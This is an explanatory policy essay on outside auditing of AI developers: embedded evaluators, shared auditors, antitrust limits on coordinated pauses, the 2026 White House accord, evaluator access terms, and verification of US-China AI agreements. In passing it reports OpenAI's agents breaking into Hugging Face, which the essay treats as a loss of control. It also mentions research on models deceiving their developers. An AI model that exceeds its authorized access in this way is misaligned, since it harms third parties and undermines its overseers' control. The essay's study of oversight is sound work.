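Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a rigorous test of a model can still miss the danger. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. Apollo's example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo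 argued that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier.

An audit of company practice checks what a company claims about its own conduct. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. For each major claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it.

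An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems. They could carry out what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment, which covers versions of a model saved during training, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and how the company responded to warning signs.

Any of these checks can become a shared audit, in which several developers accept the same auditor or the same terms so that each can rely on findings about the others. A member of the public who doubts OpenAI needs a good audit of it, but if Anthropic is deciding whether to slow down, it needs findings about OpenAI that are reliable enough to risk its own business on.

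### Why rivals might want a common auditor

Suppose X and Y are AI developers with equally good models. X would gain if both slowed down to work on safety, but it would fall behind if it slowed down while Y secretly raced ahead.

As in the missile illustration, a good auditor reduces how much X has to trust Y, because X can speed up again if the auditor catches a breach by Y early. The auditor helps less if Y has picked it and set its terms, because X can't be sure that the auditor will see the work that would reveal a breach.

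More competitors make the problem worse. If X has four rivals and thinks each is 85 percent likely to keep its word, the chance that all four do is about 52 percent, assuming they decide independently. X can watch its rivals' products, much as states watch each other's missile silos by satellite, but it can't see which models they are training or using internally.

In "Coordinated Pausing" (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a shared auditor as one way to coordinate pauses among AI developers. Under their scheme, evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers are notified and pause related work. The developers then study the danger, take precautions, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

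Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or be legally required to pause. In the fourth version, a single "mutual auditor" evaluates the models of several developers, who agree to pause if any of those models fails.

Under the collective pause, a developer whose model fails doesn't lose ground to the others, so it has less reason to hide the result. But a company that is falling behind might welcome a failure, since its own bad result would also stop the leader. The developers would therefore have to agree in advance on which work stops and for how long. They would also need every leading developer to join, because a company outside the scheme could overtake them during a pause.

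"Frontier AI Auditing" (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can support. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems at level 1 to continuous verification that would hold up against deliberate deception at level 4. The paper recommends level 1 as a general starting point and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

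These levels could help rivals compare audits by different auditors. If Anthropic had a level 2 audit and OpenAI a level 1 audit, Anthropic would know that OpenAI could more easily have concealed something from its auditor. Rivals who suspected each other of cheating would presumably want something closer to level 4, well above what the paper described as practical in the near term.

An industry standards body, under discussion in September 2026, could set common terms for several auditors, so that audits would not rely on one organization's judgment and capacity. But if the developers controlled the body, they could agree on terms that were equally comfortable for all of them and produced audits from which none of them learned much.

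### Sharing an auditor in practice

METR has already run one assessment across rival companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic collaborated closely on a risk report led by METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. One evaluator, David Rein, worked inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses a model could exploit. The AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes common terms for outside assessments, lists the report as an early use of its AEF-1 standard.

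Four competitors can therefore accept the same evaluator for the same project. But METR was studying a risk at each company, not checking a promise the four had made to one another. A company may bargain much harder over access if it expects a rival to use the findings to decide whether to race. Comparisons between the companies would also be unreliable if one opened its monitoring records and another only answered questions.

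Rivals can also check each other without an auditor. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it and Anthropic had each run their own safety evaluations on the other's publicly released models. Sharing access gave away little, because anyone could already use those models. Exchanging unreleased models would reveal far more to a competitor, so a neutral auditor would be more useful in that case.

A shared auditor creates an access problem because it learns the secrets of every company it visits. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carried Reuters reporting from October, described two precautions under discussion. Company employees might watch the evaluators work, and evaluators embedded at one developer might be barred from working at another at the same time. If the second rule applied to auditing organizations as well as individual evaluators, it would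 rule out a shared auditor.

Anthropic has placed a milder restriction on METR. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. Anthropic also generally withholds the design of its models, partly because evaluators may work for other companies.

METR now has agreements with OpenAI as well, so it is in effect a shared auditor. It can use the same methods at both companies, but if each team has to keep its evidence to itself, nobody can compare the two sets. One remedy would be a small group at METR that both companies trusted to see everything. Another would be for both teams to answer the same short list of questions, which would let rivals compare the answers without learning how either company trains its models.

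The companies also have reason to ask how secure an auditor is. In August, METR disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. That loss was minor, but an auditor holding secrets from four leading developers would be a much more attractive target.

### Antitrust law as a precondition

If X and Y agree to slow down, they are competitors agreeing to produce less. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn plain agreements among competitors to limit output, without asking whether they had good effects. Alaga and Schuett singled out antitrust as an obstacle to their scheme.

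A safety motive is not a reliable defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court held that under the Sherman Act, competitors can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

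Government encouragement isn't a reliable defense either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials knew about their scheme to support gasoline prices and went along with it. The Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain it. A president's praise for a joint slowdown therefore wouldn't protect the companies from lawsuits by a later administration, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff.

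Antitrust law leaves more room for shared checking. A 2004 statute gives standards bodies that notify the government some protection from antitrust damages, and requires courts to weigh the benefits of their work. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. METR's four-company report and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic both went ahead without a special exemption, so shared assessments evidently don't always need antitrust permission.

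The companies have a strong reason not to sign an agreement to pause, however, because even if they might win in court, they would risk damages of three times the harm. They could instead each announce their own rules for pausing, publish their audits, and decide separately how to respond to the others' results. This is legally safer but gives X a weaker assurance, since Y could change its rules at any time. The more explicitly Y says that it will pause if X does, the more its announcement looks like an invitation to collude.

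Legal permission is probably a precondition for both starting and sustaining a binding mutual pause. It would have to come from legislation or a court-tested exemption. Companies that don't want to pause can also use antitrust law as a respectable excuse, as governments that didn't want a treaty used verification. A company that was serious about pausing could ask for an exemption, and competitors would learn something about its intentions from whether it asked.

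### From a pledge to an accord

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) summarized the essay's three steps as embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

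The order makes sense, since the companies can't rely on a coordinated slowdown until someone can check it. Anthropic could also take the first step without waiting for anyone or consulting an antitrust lawyer. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would match it.

Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its more than 100 signatories included Brundage, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and staff of METR and Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator. They asked for five things:

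1. Evaluators should be independent of the company and control what they write.
2. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them disagree openly.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Any redaction should be limited in time and protect only critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.
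4. The company should not be able to retaliate through lawsuits or lost funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) listed the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

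More companies joined the accord than made the original pledges, but it committed each of them to less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord's promise as partnering with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could keep that promise by having an accounting firm visit once a year, though an evaluator with an employee's access would see far more.

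The wording mattered when OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the company saying that the assessments supported its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September 12 pledge, and he suspected the company was retreating to the weaker promise. He still thought the four evaluators were good choices and the work valuable.

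### The agreements compared

Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest.

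OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives several of Apollo's. Anthropic's terms with METR and OpenAI's terms with Apollo and Transluce differ as follows.

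| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people | A team working on site |
| Duration | Under way since October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Data, code and models relevant to four agreed claims, for set models and periods | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
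| Payment | Evaluators must not depend on Anthropic financially | OpenAI provides tools and computing | No payment; OpenAI covers computing |
| Staff approval | Team works separately from its METR colleagues | OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may talk to | OpenAI approves Transluce's team |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential material, including evidence, but not because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information |
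| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Appeal | METR may dispute redactions in public | Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its case | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |

METR has the strongest terms, apparently after hard bargaining. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both still seeking strict control over publication on October 5, and that Anthropic had softened its position by October 8. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve full reports. Within about a week, METR had the right to publish without a veto.

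METR's reputation probably helped it negotiate. A company that wants to show the public it has nothing to hide gains more from a review by a well-known critic than from one by an unknown consultant, so the critic can ask for more. Newer evaluators have less bargaining power, which may explain why Anthropic reserves the right to approve their reports.

Transluce has the clearest route for complaints. Its staff can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so people with some power over the company will see what Transluce found even if the public version is heavily cut.

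### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's program fell far short of that promise.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow assignments and that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees. She also objected that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She emphasized that employees are valuable because they bring up things an outsider has failed to ask about.

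Under Apollo's terms, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list. An employee who fears for their job probably won't make contact on those terms. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but this helps only if they already know whom to ask for.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a system for monitoring OpenAI's agents was switched off for a week in August. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records. If those records fall outside the agreed period, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions, but it can't report that the monitoring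 was off.

The rule has a legitimate purpose, since an engineer can be mistaken and publishing a false rumor would be unfair to the company and embarrassing for the evaluator. But requiring OpenAI to correct any false statement by a fixed deadline would give the same protection. After the deadline, Apollo could publish an uncorrected statement as one employee's account.

OpenAI replied mainly that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations. It expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen and to help establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

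The industry has not agreed on a standard, as OpenAI says, but the Forum had proposed a definition in its letter two months earlier. The Forum asked for the systems, data, tools and spaces available to senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments, along with candid one-on-one conversations. Anthropic used nearly the same comparison for METR. Partial models for reporting also existed. For example, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* offers general principles for different kinds of evaluators. Although the lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI began with a trial, it doesn't explain why the company promised more than the trial provides.

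Neither Transluce nor Apollo had much reason to understate what it had won. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step toward broader rights.

"Employee-like access" was a poor basis for a commitment because employees at the same company have very different levels of access. A new engineer may have no access to unreleased models, while a senior one can start an experiment on thousands of chips. Altman could promise "employee-like access" without specifying which level he meant. The parties then defined the term while negotiating what to reveal, when each company already knew which definition would suit it.

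### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published less than two weeks after the September pledges, discusses how to make the results of outside evaluations useful. An evaluator with a desk, a company laptop and thousands of documents may still be unable to determine whether a claim is true, or may determine this but be unable to show anyone else why.

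An evaluator's evidence can be weak because someone else selected it. Suppose a company has 40 internal safety tests, four of them badly designed. If Transluce chose ten at random, it would have a 70 percent chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones. If the company chose the ten, the chance could be anything from zero to 100 percent, and readers of Transluce's report could not know the figure. Transluce can ask to see more and will report what OpenAI refused, so readers could at least see that a selection was unhelpful.

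Readers face a different problem when an evaluator has seen good evidence but can't publish it. From August 12 to October 29, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It interviewed staff and saw measures of training and computing power, results for internal models, and forecasts for future ones. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions on risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact all nonpublic information and removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A German version of METR's report appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

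Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that readers would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal. The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced its narrower redaction rules, so later reports may disclose more.

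This outcome resembles the information barrier from the British and Norwegian exercises, which showed a green or red light and kept the measurement secret. A yes-or-no answer works well for checking whether a container holds plutonium, but badly when experts looking at the full evidence disagree about what it means. If X and Y want to agree on limits that a shared auditor can check without exposing secrets, they should choose ones that require as little interpretation as possible, such as limits on the amount of computing power used in a training run.

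It also matters whether someone else could repeat the test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, who emphasized evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. A second evaluator could at least check whether it gets the same result using METR's methods.

#### How the terms measure up

The companies have gone further toward meeting the Forum's condition of having several evaluators than toward meeting its other four conditions. OpenAI has four evaluators with different assignments. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio, and Faculty (the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture), and is talking to Hugging Face.

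Independence varies more. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in the organization under evaluation. But Accenture has had a large partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to bring Claude to business customers, which appears to conflict with the Forum's rule against other significant commercial business. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, though Goodfire also plans to publish some results.

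The evaluators can disclose the limits on their work, which helps readers judge a report. But OpenAI can request redactions of "other non-public information" from Transluce's report, a category much wider than the critical interests the Forum listed. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also a serious restriction, because concern about harm before release was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

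The companies can still retaliate by not inviting an evaluator back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalized the details. Even an unpaid evaluator may worry that it will lose the second assessment if its first report is harsh. A board committee would remove most of this pressure by guaranteeing the second assessment in advance, whatever the first report contained.

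Full access is still the condition that OpenAI meets least. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to full access, although the Forum's exceptions covered data about customers and other third parties, not the architecture of the company's own models.

### What a voluntary scheme can do, and what needs law

Even without a statute, a company can admit evaluators, give up its veto over their reports, fund them through an independent body and accept the same terms as its rivals. Anthropic did some of this within five weeks. Companies can also improve voluntary terms quickly, while a legislature may take years to revise a definition.

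Companies are most likely to want an audit when they expect it to go well. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) describe a tension in using evaluations to govern AI, because the companies that make and sell AI also help design and promote the tests. These companies use the results for marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. A company that chooses its evaluator, the scope and the length of the visit can keep all its promises and still receive few unwelcome findings.

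Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. The examiners report to an authority that can order changes, although much of what they find stays confidential. METR, by contrast, has a strong right to publish but no power to make Anthropic do anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

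A law can make audits compulsory. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, so a company subject to the law will not be able to avoid further audits after an unfavorable report. This would also help its rivals, who could count on the audits continuing even if the company came under new management or fell behind.

Financial auditing shows why requiring companies to have an auditor isn't enough. American law had required public companies to have independent audits since the 1930s, but in 2000 Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, and Enron's accounts proved false. In response, Congress created a public board in 2002 to oversee auditors and banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. An AI audit law needs similar rules on who appoints the auditor, what other business the auditor may do with the company, and what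 the auditor may demand to see.

Evaluators and employees also need protection that a contract can't fully provide. A company can promise not to sue METR, but only a law can protect employees who tell an evaluator about a danger, whichever developer they work for. Only a law can bind a developer that has signed no contract, and in the earlier illustration, one such developer is enough to make the other four unwilling to slow down.

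Someone also has to respond to what the auditors find. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A lawsuit is slow and comes after the damage, but it doesn't need the company's consent, and a regular audit could give a state much better evidence than it can usually get.

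Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing public law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement provides authority for more rigorous and continuing evaluation. For example, a government agency could refuse to buy a model unless its developer had accepted an audit on specified terms. The developer could decline, but it would lose a large customer. Such a requirement could apply well before 2028, and to any developer that wants government contracts.

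## AI agreements between states: which conditions exist and which are missing

Illinois can require an AI developer by law to accept an audit, but nobody has that power over the United States or China. If the two governments promised each other to limit AI, each would have to consent to the checks, as Washington and Moscow did with missile inspections. Researchers have designed such checks in some detail, but the two governments have not yet agreed on a limit to verify.

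### What an inspector would need to know

Developers train and run the most capable AI models in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips. Training a model means adjusting it using huge amounts of data, and running it means using it, for example to answer customers' questions. Suppose states A and B agree to limit how much computing either may use to train a model. A then needs to know that B's data centers ran only permitted computations.

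Satellites can show one state where another state's data center is and give some idea of how much electricity it receives, but not what the chips are computing. The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. An inspector who read everything the chips processed would also see the inspected state's models, its companies' code and perhaps its military plans.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in two. State A has to verify that state B described its declared computing accurately and that this computing followed the rules. A also has to verify that B did no undeclared computing, at known or hidden data centers. In arms control, B's list of missiles raised the same two questions of whether it was correct and whether it was complete.

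Inspectors can look for undeclared work by subtracting the computing used for declared work from the total available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. Suppose B has a data center with 100,000 chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and declares permitted work that accounts for 68 million of them. The remaining 4 million are too few for a forbidden training run that takes 10 million. But after three months B has 12 million unexplained chip-hours, and three such data centers working together would have that many after one month. Inspectors therefore need a running total for every large site.

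An accurate total wouldn't show that A and B had chosen the right limit. If a new method halves the computing that training requires, B can stay under the limit and still build a model that the treaty was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues leave this aside as a separate problem.

### The Oxford Martin proposal

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues proposed a scheme with two main parts. One is purpose-built verification hardware that B would install in its data centers. The other is a "mutually verified data center", a facility that both sides have checked and can run computations on secret material without revealing it. This facility does the job of the information barrier used in warhead exercises, but on a much larger scale.

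In outline, a scheme of this kind could work as follows.

1. A and B agree on the design of the devices, and each satisfies itself that they contain nothing hidden.
2. The devices record traces of what B's chips do, in a form that B can't alter later.
3. B declares what each computing job was for.
4. The shared data center takes a random sample of the jobs and runs parts of them again.
5. It tells A only whether the results match B's declarations and whether the jobs were permitted.

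If 20 of B's 1,000 declared jobs were pieces of a forbidden training run, a random sample of 100 would have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one. B might still escape detection by writing a job that passes the second run while hiding its true purpose. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard: developers will be able to spread training across many small data centers, algorithms may improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to govern even that work. They concluded that states can't yet verify rules on data center computing but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

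Other kinds of agreement look easier. States could already verify that they were pooling resources for a common project, since the institution running the project would normally tell its members how it used those resources. An agreement to share chips or knowledge works only if the sender can tolerate the risk that the receiver will misuse them.

Harack and colleagues' main exception to their optimism is AI-enabled weapons. They rate the verifiability of rules on these weapons as "very limited" today and expect it would still be only "limited" after five years of serious work. They blame technical limits and political sensitivity, and expect the political difficulty to remain even with the most suitable methods.

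Inspectors can't watch state B's drone as they would a building full of chips, because the drone moves around. If they study its targeting software, they may learn how to fool it. Even if they confirm that it waits for a human order before firing, B can change the software after they leave. Inspecting the software in a shared data center could protect B's secrets but would not stop B from changing the software afterwards.

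The proposal for data centers also depends on politics more than its timetable suggests. B would have to let A help design devices that sit beside some of B's most valuable machines, and the two would have to agree on where to build the shared data center and who should guard it. Engineers can reduce what each side has to take on trust, but a "serious effort" to build the devices and the data center already requires considerable cooperation.

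### What the designs take for granted

Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification, drawing on published research and 18 interviews with experts. Their working paper had not yet gone through formal peer review. The layers are:

1. security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do
2. network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure such things as electricity use, to test whether the declared work adds up
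4. programs that let employees report violations confidentially
5. interviews with employees
6. each state's own intelligence work.

They described the layers as largely independent and thought that a full version of any one could verify compliance alone. This redundancy helps against technical failure, because an engineer may still report a forbidden training run if a sensor breaks. But it gives less protection against a political breakdown. If B withdrew its consent, A would lose the taps, the sensors, the interviews and probably the chip logs all at once. A would then have to rely on its spies and on any employee willing to risk contacting them.

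Scher and Thiergart asked how the United States and China could check each other if both were determined to make an agreement work. They considered three tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips were not doing a large training run, and making sure that a safety test used the right model. For most of these tasks, they preferred advanced technology but accepted simpler substitutes, such as having inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed.

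The three reports differ in what they need before checking can start.

| | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political will | Enough to support years of investment | May come from a severe shared danger | Assumed at the start |
| Site access | To install devices and check the shared data center | To install taps and sensors and interview staff | Extensive, and able to replace missing technology |
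| Secure chips | New verification hardware in data centers | Essential for one layer of the six | Needed for remote checks but not for counting chips in person |
| Lead time | A few years of serious effort | Short for staff-based layers, longer for the others | None for simple inspections, years for most other methods |

Under Scher and Thiergart's substitution, the parties would have to choose how far to rely on devices instead of inspectors. With little technology, B has to let foreigners into its data centers, but with better technology it can keep most of them out and reveal less. As with managed access, a B that refuses the inspectors may accept the devices, even though it wants an agreement no more than before.

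Chip security is a separate problem, because B may not trust the company that made the chips. American companies design most of the leading AI chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest of them, to explain suspected "backdoors" in a chip sold in China, and Nvidia denied there were any. Beijing could see a chip that reports its location to an inspector as having just such a backdoor. Baker and colleagues advise particular caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

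### Whether to build the tools first

The case for building verification tools before there is an agreement has four steps.

1. Some governments would limit AI if they could be sure that their rivals were doing the same.
2. They can't be sure now, because they have no acceptable way to check what a rival's chips compute.
3. The tools for checking will take years to develop.
4. So governments should start building them before they agree on limits.

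Critics mainly dispute the first step, arguing that a government that expects to gain from racing ahead won't use the tools, however good they are. Keith Payne's view that hostile states won't limit what they consider critical would also apply to AI.

It is hard to tell from governments' statements who is right about this. A government that wants limits but thinks they can't be checked has little reason to propose any, so it looks much like a government that doesn't want them. Good verification tools would help to distinguish the two, because the first government would become more interested in limits once the tools existed, while the second might find another objection.

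The second step is too strong as a general claim. The inspectors Scher and Thiergart describe could start counting chips without any new technology if both governments admitted them. The lack of tools therefore doesn't prevent every agreement, but it means governments must want an agreement more strongly to reach one.

Critics have less to say against the third step. A political opening may not last long enough to build the verification tools. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that severe danger can make rivals cooperate quickly. Less than a year after the crisis, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without entering each other's territory. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections. If an AI disaster made two governments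 willing to accept limits, but that willingness lasted two years and the tools took five years to build, starting after the disaster would be too late.

Harack and colleagues cite the INF Treaty as historical support, saying that new ways of verifying missiles helped make it possible. Critics can respond that American, Russian and IAEA experts developed a device for checking weapons material, but it never led to an inspection regime.

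The satellites that preceded the 1972 missile limits are better evidence than the INF Treaty that verification tools can make an agreement possible. In the INF case, Gorbachev's willingness to admit inspectors changed more than the equipment did. But a state needs its rival's permission to install a sensor in the rival's data center, whereas neither superpower needed the other's permission to launch a satellite. Early work on AI verification can make an agreement easier and quicker to reach, but it is therefore less likely than satellites were to work for a government whose rival refuses to cooperate.

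### Symmetry and the Uppsala scores

Some of the disagreement is about which political conditions produce strong verification. One candidate is symmetry, where both sides have similar capabilities and equal reason to demand checks. If states A and B each have 100 missiles, A can offer access to its bases in exchange for access to B's. If only B has missiles, A must offer some other inducement.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tried to measure how demanding verification is in 31 arms control agreements, scoring each from 0 to 100 using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. The scores combine six features: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, how automatically an inspection can begin, how much of a weapon's life the checks cover, whether the inspectors are independent, and whether the treaty provides for national technical means.

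Two features, the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, each have a weight of 2, while automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life each have a weight of 1.5. Independence and national technical means have lower weights because Wan and colleagues regarded them as part of a treaty's institutional structure rather than as direct checks on weapons.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
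| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than the others. Danger clearly wasn't the whole explanation, though, because the Biological Weapons Convention scored very low for a treaty on such dangerous weapons. Wan and colleagues attributed the highest scores to political symmetry, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union were equally motivated and able to demand rigorous checks from each other.

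That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. None of the six features measures symmetry, so Wan and colleagues inferred its influence from which treaties ranked highest. START I and the Biological Weapons Convention also differ in what they control. Missiles are much easier to count than microbes, so one would expect START I to have stronger verification even if symmetry had no effect.

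The Iran deal does not fit the explanation well, since it came fourth even though Iran accepted intrusive inspections that the six powers did not accept in return. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 does not fit well either, because it had effectively the same two principal parties as START I but no verification measures of its own. Symmetry seems to be neither necessary for strong verification nor enough to produce it, though it may still help.

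The rankings also depend on the weights. Suppose one treaty gets full marks for access and half marks for independence, a second gets the reverse, and they are otherwise equal. The first ranks higher if access has twice the weight of independence, but they tie if the weights are equal. Someone interested in third-party verification might reasonably give independence more weight. Wan and colleagues let users change the weights in an interactive tool.

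The study came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 with about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students. It is useful as a quick comparison of what treaties contain, but its scores are given to more decimal places than the method can support. The scores also measure only how much checking a treaty provided for, not whether the treaty worked.

Wan and colleagues think reporting requirements and agreed triggers for action are more feasible for AI than deep access to systems or training data. If they are right, early AI agreements will lack one of the two features they weighted most heavily.

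### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that officials from the two countries discussed a communication channel for AI concerns on September 20. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

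Trump and Xi then met in Washington. They agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

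On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either side could also use the channel to alert the other to a serious incident. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

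The day after the next summit, held in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent made a larger claim. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

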